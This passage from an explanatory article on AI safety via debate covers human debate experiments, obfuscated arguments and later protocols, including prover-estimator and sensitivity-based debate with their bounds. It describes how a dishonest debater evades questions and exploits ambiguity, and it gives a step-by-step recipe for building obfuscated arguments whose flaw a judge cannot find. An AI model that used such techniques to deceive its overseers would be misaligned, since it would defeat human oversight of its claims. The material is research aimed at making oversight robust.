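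They took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water. The researchers looked for questions that the debaters understood well, that confused intelligent judges, and that no single argument could settle. They rejected a question about slinky toys because videos showed the answer but nobody on the team could explain it.

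At first, the debaters exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters, and the researchers showed the transcripts to workers recruited online, many of whom rushed. The team then switched to intelligent, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each problem, but the debates were still unreliable. For later experiments, Barnes and Christiano accepted only judges who got all five questions right on a critical-reasoning test and at least one easy physics question wrong.

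The team then repeatedly ran debates, identified how the dishonest debater was winning and changed the rules to prevent it. The dishonest debater often evaded questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them or changing the subject. In response, the researchers divided the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims. One disputed objection then became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

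This made ambiguity a bigger problem. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, a dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement would increase when the air escaped, so the water would spill over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. Under one meaning the displacement increased, and under the other an increase would cause a spill, but neither meaning made both claims true. The debater used whichever meaning suited the claim being challenged.

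The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent saved just after the opponent made a statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't tailor its answer. Human debaters had to imitate this, for example by bringing in a teammate who had read the debate only up to that point. With computationally unlimited debaters, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, which allows exponentially long proofs.

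An earlier experiment by Irving and colleagues also shows the value of making debaters commit to an answer. Two search programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing six pixels to a trained classifier. The honest program won 88.9% of games when the dishonest program had to name a digit in advance, but only 74.4% when it did not have to.

Barnes and Christiano report fixes for several other problems:

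- A debater could make only true claims that were misleading together. The new rules let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer.
- A debater could keep sending the debate back to the same question. Choosing the next topic now cost a small part of the score, which an honest debater could win back by exposing a flaw.
- Judging each claim by who came closer encouraged overconfidence. If a claim is 98% likely to be true, a debater who says 99.99% beats one who says 98% in 98 cases out of 100. The researchers switched to a scoring rule that punishes confident mistakes heavily. With a logarithmic rule, for example, the average penalty is about 0.18 for saying 99.99% and 0.10 for saying 98%.
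- A debater might know that two claims can't both be true, but not which is false. Giving each a 50% chance hides this, so the new rules let the debater say that the second claim has no chance of being true if the first is.

All of these help an honest debater who knows where the flaw is, or at least which combination of claims is impossible. The researchers found no similar fix for arguments that neither debater could untangle.

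### How to build an obfuscated argument

An early case arose when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But a series of plausible claims based on Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, suggested that water would squirt further from one pipe. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

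Barnes and Christiano later devised a procedure for constructing such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should be relevant and sound like something an honest person would say. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeats the process for each of these two claims. After enough repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to make the false answer easy to defend.

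Formal logic provides a simple version. Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that 8,633 is prime. She makes two subclaims:

1. It rained in Bali on 1 March 1950.
2. If it rained in Bali on 1 March 1950, then 8,633 is prime.

In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If it rained, the second subclaim is false, and if it didn't, the first one is. Nobody can tell which is false without knowing the weather that day. Alice can then split each subclaim in the same way, using another fact that neither debater knows. Every repetition doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one of them false. Ten repetitions give 1,024 claims, each with about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

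The recipe for an obfuscated argument asks for relevant subclaims because a judge would be suspicious of an irrelevant one, such as a claim about the weather in Bali. Barnes and Christiano wrote dishonest arguments for three physics problems, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in any of the arguments without checking every claim.

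The researchers hoped that honest arguments would at least look different from obfuscated ones, perhaps by being shorter and simpler or by following the reasoning that led to the answer. But experts often use shortcuts and intuitions that a layperson has no reason to trust, so they have to construct a longer argument for the judge. In one honest argument, expanding less than half of the tree produced about 30 claims. An error in any one of many claims could undermine the conclusion, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a small claim to favour the honest side.

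The judge therefore hears much the same thing in both cases. One debater presents a long argument and says an error is unlikely, and the other says there is probably an error somewhere. One commenter suggested that the debaters could argue about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes replied that an expert who has solved many physics problems may be suspicious because an approach seems messier than it should be, which is hard to prove to someone without that experience.

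### What bounded debaters can establish

Barnes and Christiano concluded that they had been too optimistic in hoping that debaters could use their knowledge to guide a judge through a small part of an argument far too large for anyone to write out. If the honest debater has limited computing power, they think we can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with the same resources. For debaters that run in polynomial time, this reduces the class of questions debate can settle from PSPACE to MA (Merlin–Arthur), the questions that a polynomial-time checker with access to random numbers can settle by reading a proof.

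One commenter proposed that each debater write out a full argument in advance, so that the opponent could quote any unsupported passage. Barnes agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano note that for arguments that short, a model trained to imitate a human checker could simply read the whole argument.

After random checks, a judge can still trust two kinds of argument, those small enough for the checks to find a single error and those robust enough to stay correct unless they contain many errors. Suppose training allows 1,000 random checks. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, the checks have a 63% chance of finding the error. With a million steps and one error, the chance is 0.1%. But if the million-step argument fails only when at least 1% of its steps are wrong, the checks will find an error in a failed argument more than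 99.99% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither small nor robust enough. Some knowledge may have no convincing step-by-step argument. Barnes told the podcaster Daniel Filan in 2021 that a model may rely on a rule of thumb because the rule worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model would have to state how well the rule worked on different parts of the training data, which the model is unlikely to have retained.

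The same problem affects amplification. Irving and colleagues had already noted that PSPACE can be defined equivalently by polynomial-length games, like debate, or by polynomial-depth recursion, like amplification. In amplification, the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. Barnes argues briefly that, without unpacking the whole tree, nobody can distinguish a tree that uses such a decomposition and gets the wrong answer from a good tree that gets the right one.

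Suppose a person wants to know whether a large number is prime and asks 1,000 assistants to look for factors, each in a different range. Only one range contains a factor, and it is too hard for any assistant to find. If they all report that they found nothing and the person concludes that the number is prime, 99.9% of the subanswers are right but the final answer is wrong. Distillation would then teach the next model to give the wrong answer. A progress measure based on the average accuracy of subanswers would show almost perfect performance.

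### Whether obfuscation is common in practice

Researchers disagree about how often this problem will arise. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) identifies obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to reach the verdict that a complete examination would give. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) go further, saying that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the earlier human debates and that training may tend towards it in some settings. In their protocol, the opponent assigns probabilities to subclaims instead of finding the false one.

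In the interview with Filan, Barnes was more cautious about the evidence, saying that the team hadn't robustly shown that debaters could produce obfuscated arguments at will. They had written several, looked them over and judged that someone could become good at writing them with practice. They also hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The honest debaters may have chosen poor arguments, and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence, so that no single error could be fatal.

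Later experiments have mostly used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say these experiments show some positive signs that debate makes verdicts more accurate on standard datasets. This could mean that obfuscation is rare in practice, but some debate researchers think the experiments had too little statistical power to detect it. Debate can significantly improve average accuracy and still leave judges wrong on many questions. Barnes and colleagues had dropped baseline comparisons for a related reason. They wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage.

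The choice of questions matters as much as the number of debates. If an argument is short enough for the debaters to check every step, an honest debater can find any flaw, and the experiment provides little evidence about obfuscation. A better test would use questions that debaters can answer confidently by one method but can't check step by step by another. For example, the Miller–Rabin test can show that a number is composite even when the debaters can't find its factors.

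## Prover-estimator debate: assigning probabilities to subclaims

Bob can't refute an obfuscated argument because its one false claim is somewhere in a tree too large for either debater to search. One remedy is to accept only arguments short enough for Alice to write out in full. Another is to ask Bob only how likely each claim is to be true, instead of asking him to find the false one.

### Writing out the whole argument

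*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) takes the first approach. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the reasoning has T steps, an honest debater needs computation on the order of T log T, while the number of human judgements stays fixed however large T is. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. Obfuscation fails because a person could check any single step, so if Bob can predict human judgements, he will find a false step by going through the list.

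People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol has Alice predict what share of them would accept each step. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, for example, she might leave out a study because she predicts that 75% of raters would call its method flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks some raters and compares their answers with her prediction. Errors of about 1/T per step can add up to a different conclusion over T steps. The guarantee therefore requires that the conclusion's probability change by less than K times the largest change in any one judgement. The number of human judgements is fixed for a given K and grows as K². With the constants in the published protocol, one disputed step takes about 20 million judgements at K = 1.

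The greater drawback is the length of the argument. A model that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post to the 2023 paper, considers reasoning with t steps, each of which takes a person t smaller steps to check. With t = 1,000, the full argument has a million steps. If Bob could pick one step for Alice to expand, she would need to write only 2,000, the 1,000 original steps and 1,000 more for the one he picked. But this makes obfuscation possible again, because Alice can invent answers to steps that neither debater can evaluate. The post suggests letting Bob challenge Alice with a similar problem in which he has planted the solution. This works in some cases and fails in others.

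### The protocol

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the recursion but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, splits each claim and chooses which subclaim to pursue. Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. The debate runs as follows, with q subclaims per split and d splits in all:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A computer draws yes or no with that probability, and Alice earns a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
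2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. The computer draws true or false for each subclaim from Bob's probabilities and works out whether those draws make the current claim true. Alice gains the gap between this result and Bob's earlier probability if she named the right direction, and loses it if she named the wrong one.
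5. Alice picks a subclaim to pursue. Bob's probability for it carries over, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After d splits, a human judges the last subclaim, and Alice gains or loses the gap between that verdict and Bob's probability.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stability parameter ρ bounds how strongly small errors in subclaims can change the conclusion, and the rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level down. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the opening reward is up to 1/256, the rewards for the three consistency checks are up to 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the reward for the human verdict is up to 1.

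Suppose Alice again claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Bob knows that one range contains a factor, but not which one. He gives each of her ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true, but correlates them so that exactly one is false. Under his estimates, the subclaims always imply that the number is composite, as he said at the start, so Alice gets no reward from the consistency check.

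Alice now picks a range and says that 90% is too low. If the factor is equally likely to be in any range, she is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1 (before scaling) each time, but loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. Bob had to find the factor to win in the older protocol, but here he only has to be honest about not knowing where it is. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing code that puts all its logic into one giant function. A reviewer can reasonably expect such code to be full of bugs without being able to point to one.

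### Soundness and the distance to the truth

In less tidy cases, the probabilities Bob should give are harder to work out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he needs only probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the true answers. More exactly, for any test that consults Alice's strategy a few times and returns a score between −1 and 1, the average score on the true answers must be within δ of the average score on answers drawn from Bob's probabilities.

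The proof fixes Alice's strategy and builds Bob's by online gradient descent, which takes a small step to reduce each new measure of error. Bob first gives every combination of true and false subclaims the same probability. If some test separates his answers from the truth by δ or more, he shifts his probabilities slightly to reduce the difference. He repeats this until no test separates them by that much.

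A potential function shows that the process must end. Let v(t) be Bob's probabilities after t corrections, v* the true answers, g(t) the direction of the correction and s its size, so that v(t+1) = v(t) − s·g(t). Expanding the square gives

‖v(t+1) − v*‖² = ‖v(t) − v*‖² − 2s⟨g(t), v(t) − v*⟩ + s²‖g(t)‖².

The term in angle brackets measures how far the test separates Bob's answers from the truth, and it is at least δ. If every g(t) has length at most G, each correction lowers the squared distance by at least 2sδ − s²G². Setting s = δ/G² makes this lower bound δ²/G². The squared distance starts at no more than some D² and can't fall below zero, so there can be at most D²G²/δ² corrections.

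With q subclaims there are 2^q combinations of true and false, so G² is at most 2^q. Bob starts by giving every combination equal probability, so D² is less than 1. With four subclaims and δ = 0.01, there can therefore be at most 16/0.0001 = 160,000 corrections.

Bansal and Gupta (2017), in *Potential-Function Proofs for First-Order Methods*, use the same distance, divided by 2s, as a potential to prove the standard regret bound, which limits how much worse the method does on average than the best fixed choice. In each step, the excess loss plus the change in potential is at most sG²/2. Over T steps with the best choice of s, the average excess loss is then at most DG/√T. If every correction starts from an excess of at least δ, T can't be more than D²G²/δ², the same limit as before. If a correction produces numbers that aren't valid probabilities, Bob moves to the nearest valid ones, which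 Bansal and Gupta show never takes him further from the truth.

This potential measures the distance to the right answers rather than to a training target. The process stops when Alice can no longer exploit the remaining error, which can happen while that distance is still large, as when Bob assigns each of the ten ranges a probability of 90%.

Nobody can run this correction process, because every correction uses the true answers. It is only a way to prove that a suitable Bob exists and to limit the size of the circuit that implements him. The circuit reproduces Bob's final probabilities by replaying the corrections. Each correction takes a limited number of calls to Alice's strategy, so fewer corrections mean a smaller circuit. Training would have to find such a Bob without access to the true answers.

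Once Bob's probabilities pass every test, Alice can gain at most 2δ on average from each consistency check and from the human verdict. Almost all her remaining reward comes from the opening draw, and she earns it about as often as her answer is correct.

### Completeness and stability

An honest Alice has the opposite problem, because Bob can assign low probabilities to true claims. She answers everything truthfully and pursues the subclaim on which Bob's probability is furthest from the truth. This works only if a large error about the main claim forces Bob to make a noticeable error about some subclaim.

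An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most e in the probability of each subclaim change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρe. Suppose Alice argues that Bali is warm in February because more than half of 12 travel guides say so, and eight of them do. Overturning this conclusion takes two mistakes among those eight. If Bob's probability for each guide is off by at most 1%, the expected number of mistakes is at most 0.08, so two or more happen at most 4% of the time. This argument therefore has ρ = 4. If only seven guides agreed, one mistake would be enough and ρ would be 7. An argument that needed all 12 guides to agree would have ρ = 12. (Query complexity theory calls the same quantity fractional block sensitivity.)

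Suppose ρ = 4 and d = 3. Let e₀ be the error in Bob's probability for the original claim, and let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be his largest errors after the first, second and third splits. The table shows the most Bob can gain at each stage, compared with telling the truth throughout.

| Stage | Largest reward | Most Bob can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Opening draw | 1/256 | e₀/256 |
| First split | 1/64 | e₁/16 − e₀/64 |
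| Second split | 1/16 | e₂/4 − e₁/16 |
| Third split | 1/4 | e₃ − e₂/4 |
| Human verdict | 1 | −e₃ |

At the first split, for example, Bob's subclaims can support an error of at most 4e₁ in the original claim. The consistency check penalises him for the rest of e₀, which gives (4e₁ − e₀)/64. The column sums to −3e₀/256, so any error about the original claim loses Bob more reward than it gains him. If he makes no such error, Alice receives the full opening reward of 1/256.

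For example, Bob might deprive Alice of her 1/256 reward by saying that a true claim has no chance of being true. If he tells the truth after the first split, the inconsistency earns her a reward of 1/64. To remain consistent, he has to be off by at least 1/4 on some subclaim, then 1/16 at the next level, then 1/64 at the one after that, where Alice receives 1/64 from the human verdict. Stability lets Bob shrink his error by a factor of 4 at each level, but the rewards grow by the same factor, so he gains nothing.

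Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as a sum, but it also has a potential function across levels. After k splits, its value is e_k·ρ^(k−d), which in this example gives e₀/64, e₁/16, e₂/4 and then e₃. At each split, Bob gains at most the increase in this value. The human verdict then penalizes him for all of it.

### What the bounds guarantee

On every question for which Alice can find a stable argument and answer every subclaim, honesty gives her an expected reward of at least

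1/ρ^(d+1).

Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob of limited size can hold her average reward over all questions to

(share of questions Alice answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is the extra reward that Bob's imperfect probabilities allow. Only the first bound requires stability. Without it, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest Alice still can't gain.

Developers can also use these bounds to check training. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an average reward near 1/256 means that Alice is nearly always correct, as long as Bob is playing close to his best response. A much lower average means that she is giving wrong answers or lacks stable arguments for the right ones.

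But the difference between honesty and dishonesty is small. If Alice answers 5% of questions wrongly, her maximum falls by only 0.0002, while the human verdict alone can move her reward by 1 in either direction. η must be small enough not to obscure this difference, so the proof sets it to ε/ρ^(d+1), where ε is the chosen error tolerance. With ε = 0.01, η is about 0.00004. If neither debater could then gain more than 0.00004 by changing strategy, the proof shows that Alice is wrong on fewer than 5ε, or 5%, of questions.

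Up to a constant, the size of Bob's circuit is at most

q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question. The factor 1/η² alone comes to about 655 million, and each extra level multiplies it by ρ², or 16. The factor 2^(3q) arises because Bob keeps a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. It is 4,096 for four subclaims, but about 69 billion for the 12 travel guides.

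An extra level also multiplies the number of claims at the bottom of the tree by q. On these bounds, Bob's computation grows more slowly than the tree only if q is greater than ρ², and even then the tree must be very deep before this slower growth makes up for the factor 2^(3q). These are upper limits, so a real estimator might need far less computation. The reduction in human effort is more immediate, because a person judges only one small claim per debate.

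### The 2026 correction

The main theorem in the first preprint (June 2025) relied on a faulty definition of stability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in a July 2026 version. The original definition bounded Bob's error on each subclaim, given any outcome for the earlier ones, and required the error in the conclusion to be smaller than that bound. In effect, errors had to shrink on the way up the tree, with ρ = 1/2 in the main theorem.

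The corrected definition limits only the overall probability of each subclaim, so Bob's errors can be correlated. Suppose that all 12 guides say Bali is warm, and Bob treats all 12 as saying the opposite 1% of the time. His probabilities for the subclaims and the conclusion are then all off by one point. Bob can make the conclusion's error larger by misreading six guides 1% of the time and the other six 1% of the time, at different times. Six mistakes are enough to end the majority, so he gets the conclusion wrong 2% of the time. ρ is at least 1 for any conclusion that its subclaims could overturn.

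The correction therefore replaces a factor that shrinks errors with one that may enlarge them, and relies on rewards that grow at the same rate. The rewards now grow by a factor of ρ per level, whereas in the original version they grew by 8/ε, or 800 at ε = 0.01.

### Fragile arguments and unreliable equilibria

Before the correction, Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, saying that the stability requirement ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected definition allows such proofs, but the guarantee is weak. If Alice repeatedly splits a proof of 1,024 steps in half, each split has ρ = 2 and there are ten splits, so she is guaranteed only 1/2,048 of the reward scale for being honest. Doubling the length of the proof halves this guarantee. Bob can defeat many true arguments of this kind by expressing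 a little doubt about every step.

Barnes also said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples that motivated the problem. The aim in those examples was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge could always be safe by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated. On this view, prover-estimator debate removes the incentive to obfuscate but doesn't settle how many useful arguments would still be accepted.

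The 2025 version suggested making arguments more stable by deciding each basic claim with a vote over several independent pieces of evidence. However, the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. If the pieces share an error, the vote may change the answer to the original question, so safety then also depends on independence. Independent evidence also can't bring ρ much below 2 under the corrected definition if the argument uses a majority vote, as the example of the unanimous travel guides shows.

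Even for stable arguments, the guarantee holds only on average across questions, so Alice could still be wrong on a few important ones. The payoff from a single debate is weak evidence of whether her answer was right. An answer counts as right if human judges would reach it after examining everything, so the protocol inherits any systematic mistakes they make.

The result also depends on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Alice commits first, and the proof builds Bob to counter her. When training changes Alice, the old Bob may no longer be adequate, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes this kind of equilibrium as harder to train than one in which honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does. Irving added in the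 comments that Bob must know what Alice knows, for example because both are copies of one model. A stronger Alice may be able to exploit errors that Bob can't see.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train a prover and an estimator on questions about long reading passages, using language models with one, three and eight billion parameters. They updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims drifted from the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

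Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, not just to the models' small size. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, since the models struggled even to split claims coherently. They also trained the estimator to match a stronger language model's answers instead of using the protocol's rewards, and they included no deliberately obfuscated arguments. The result shows that two models won't necessarily learn the equilibrium just because the rules reward it, though Guan and Hou don't regard it as a refutation of the theory.

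## Debate that limits how far a conclusion depends on single subclaims

In prover-estimator debate, Bob needs a strategy fitted to the particular Alice he faces, and training may not find one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, October 2026) gives him a simpler task. Bob works out how much Alice's conclusion depends on each subclaim, then picks one at random, with a higher chance of picking those the conclusion depends on more. He doesn't have to find the false subclaim or estimate how likely each one is to be true.

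### The protocol

Before the debate starts, everyone agrees on the number of levels d, a limit ρ on sensitivity and a rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote. Alice then answers the question. Each level runs as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and says whether each is true. She loses at once if her answers, combined by the agreed rule, don't support what she said about the current claim.
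2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

After d levels, a human judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the human's, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

Each split must also be valid, meaning that correct answers to the subclaims would give the correct answer to the claim. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily check this. If people accept an invalid split, the conclusion can be false even when every subclaim is true, and Bob will then have no false subclaim to find.

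### Fractional block sensitivity

Alice argued earlier that Bali is warm because eight of 12 travel guides say so. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims for which reversing all of Alice's answers would reverse her conclusion. The subclaims about any two of those eight guides form a sensitive block, because reversing both answers would leave six of 12 guides, which is not a majority.

To calculate fractional block sensitivity, give each sensitive block B a weight w(B) of zero or more. For each subclaim, the blocks that contain it may have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this allows:

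maximise Σ w(B), where Σ w(B) ≤ 1 over the blocks containing any one subclaim.

The eight guides form 28 pairs, and each guide belongs to seven of them. Giving every pair a weight of 1/7 satisfies the limit and makes the total 28/7 = 4.

This is a linear program, and every linear program has a companion, called its dual. Here the dual puts weights t(i) on the subclaims instead of the blocks:

minimise Σ t(i), where Σ t(i) ≥ 1 over the subclaims in any one sensitive block.

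Every sensitive block includes at least two of the eight guides, so a weight of 1/2 on each guide is enough, and the total is again 4. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing as many blocks as possible and the second as hitting every block. The two programs always have the same optimal total, so ρ is exactly 4 here.

If the conclusion needs all q subclaims to be true, each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. Each gets weight 1 in both programs, so ρ = q.

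Bob uses the weights t(i) to choose a subclaim. In the travel guide example, he picks each of the eight with probability 1/8. If Alice's conclusion is false, she must have given false answers about at least two of them, so he has at least a 1/4 chance of picking one of those. Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity* studies similar random spot checks, in which a verifier examines parts of an input and rejects if they differ from what the input should contain.

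The weights matter more when some subclaims are more important than others. Suppose the agreed rule also requires an official weather record to show that Bali is warm. The record alone is a sensitive block, so it needs a weight of 1, and ρ rises to 5. Bob picks the record with probability 1/5 and each of the eight guides with probability 1/10. Whether Alice lied about the record or about two guides, he has a 1/5 chance of finding a lie. If he chose evenly among the nine subclaims, he would have only a 1/9 chance of finding a false record.

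Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this ρ equals the stability parameter of prover-estimator debate. If the errors in each block B occur together with probability e·w(B), each subclaim is wrong at most a fraction e of the time, but the conclusion is wrong a fraction ρe of the time.

Bob's calculation uses only the agreed rule and Alice's answers, so he doesn't need to know anything about Bali. He also doesn't need to factor RSA-2048. Alice's claim that none of ten ranges contains a factor has ρ = 10, so she loses immediately under a limit of 4. But the calculation can be large, because 99 subclaims have about 6 × 10²⁹ subsets, any of which might be a sensitive block. For a majority vote, Bob can use symmetry to get the answer without listing the subsets.

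### Why false answers get caught

Let P(k) be the probability that, with k levels left, Alice has already lost or is defending a false answer. If her opening answer is false, P(d) = 1. The proof shows that P falls by at most a factor of ρ at each level.

If Alice has already lost, or loses at this level by failing a check, there is nothing left to prove. Suppose instead that she defends a false answer and passes both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly.

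- B can't be empty. The split is valid, so if all her answers were right, they would support the right answer to the current claim, and she would have failed the first check.
- B is a sensitive block. Reversing exactly the answers in B makes them all correct, which reverses the conclusion.
- The weights t(i) in B therefore add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, because Alice passed the second check.
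- Bob therefore picks a subclaim in B with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice is then defending a false answer with k − 1 levels left.

So P(k − 1) ≥ P(k)/ρ. After d levels, P(0) ≥ ρ^(−d). At that point Alice has either lost already or given a false answer to a question that the human can judge, so she loses.

We can also write this argument with a potential function, though Li and colleagues don't. The quantity P(k)·ρ^(−k) starts at ρ^(−d), never falls as the debate moves down the tree, and ends at the probability that Alice loses.

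P stayed at 1 in the 2018 proof, but could fall by a factor of q per level when Bob had to guess. The new protocol replaces q with ρ, which helps only if the argument has some redundancy. If Alice keeps splitting a 1,024-step proof in half, Bob's chance of finding the flawed step is still 1/1,024, the same as if he picked a step at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest treating such arguments separately, for example by requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

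### The cost of a thousand debates

Suppose each claim depends on a majority of 99 published studies, and Alice says that 66 of them support it. The majority fails only if at least 17 of those 66 answers are false, so ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. With five levels and a limit of 4 on ρ, Bob catches a false answer in at least 1 in 1,024 (4⁵) debates. The full tree has 99⁵ small claims at the bottom, or about 9.5 billion.

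Catching a false answer takes at most 1,024 debates on average, and about 3,100 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. Each debate requires one human judgement and 495 answers from Alice, so 1,024 debates require about 507,000 answers. If Alice wrote out the whole argument, as in doubly-efficient debate, this could reduce the human's work to one judgement, but she would have to write billions of steps.

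Repetition works because an honest Alice never loses, provided she can answer every subclaim and keep the sensitivity within the limit. A single loss therefore shows that she was wrong or lacked a suitable argument. But this assumes the human always judges correctly. If the human misjudges a random 0.1% of small claims, an honest Alice has more than a 95% chance of losing at least one of 3,100 debates. She would lose about one debate in 1,000, while a dishonest Alice might lose only two in 1,000. Developers would then have to compare these rates instead of looking for a single loss.

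Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal work on debate treats human judgements as defining what is correct. They instead model a person who makes mistakes, and find the same trade-off, in which each extra check guards against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail.

### Honesty against any opponent

Unlike the average-case Stackelberg guarantee of prover-estimator debate, the new guarantee holds for every question, and Bob can follow the same procedure whatever Alice does. Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, but they give no experimental evidence that this makes training easier.

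The description is exact for an honest Alice with a suitable argument, because no strategy can do better than winning every time. It is looser for Bob, because if he knew that Alice always lied about the third guide, he would do better to pick that guide every time. Choosing at random guarantees him a minimum chance of success against any Alice.

Bob's procedure is fixed, so an ordinary program could carry it out whenever the agreed rule is precise enough. Irving and colleagues feared a cycle in which debaters lose the ability to expose lies. Using a program for Bob would prevent this because the program would not change during training.

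But the incentive to be honest is weak in a single debate. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, a dishonest Alice may win 1,023 debates out of 1,024. Suppose she knows the right answer but has only a fragile argument for it. She loses immediately if she is honest, but almost certainly wins if she gives the wrong answer and invents a majority of studies to support it. Developers would need to penalise a loss about 1,000 times as heavily as they reward a win, or reward Alice only if she survives thousands of debates on the same question. Prover-estimator debate avoids this particular problem because its rewards keep a dishonest Alice's average gain close to zero.

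### Why no similar protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of human judgements needed. They combine Bob and the judge into a single checker who can see the whole tree of claims, talk to Alice and choose each question based on earlier answers. The checker may ask for m human judgements. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, some change to the human judgements reverses the truth of the main claim but changes the checker's probability of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d.

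The travel guides show why. Suppose the checker examines two of the eight guides. If we choose a pair of guides at random, each guide has a 1/4 chance of being in it, so the checker examines half a guide from that pair on average (2 × 1/4). There must therefore be at least one pair for which the checker has at most a 1/2 chance of examining either guide. If Alice's answers about that pair are false, her conclusion is false, but at least half the time the checker gets the same answers as if it were true.

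The two linear programs describe a game of hide-and-seek in which Alice uses the weights on blocks to choose where to hide errors, and Bob uses the weights on subclaims to choose where to look. Because the two totals are equal, neither side can improve on a 1/ρ chance of discovery per choice. These chances multiply across levels, giving 1/ρ^d for the whole tree. Li and colleagues note that results in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) lead to the same rate.

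A checker that is right 95% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, must have a probability of accepting that is at least 0.9 higher when the claim is true than when it is false. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that requires at least 0.9 × 1,024, or about 922, judgements. The protocol needs about 3,100, so no improvement could reduce the number by much more than a factor of three.

The bound applies to every protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, where the only way to learn what a person thinks about a claim is to ask. Under this assumption, a person's judgements of some claims reveal nothing about their judgements of others, but in practice they often do. For example, someone who distrusts one study's method will probably distrust another study that uses it. The proof also requires the small claims to be distinct, because one judgement would settle them all if they were equivalent.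 The bound is for a given tree, so a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion could still be easier to check.

The 922 judgements include any that Bob consults while searching. If he can predict the judge accurately, he could explore a thousand paths himself and show the human only one that ends in a false claim. Human effort could then be very small, but it would depend on how well Bob predicts the judge.

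Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption. Some classical proof systems achieve much more by using the inner workings of a calculation, but applying them to human judgement would require something like its source code. Li and colleagues find this implausible but leave open whether a milder relaxation could help.

### Proofs without an opponent

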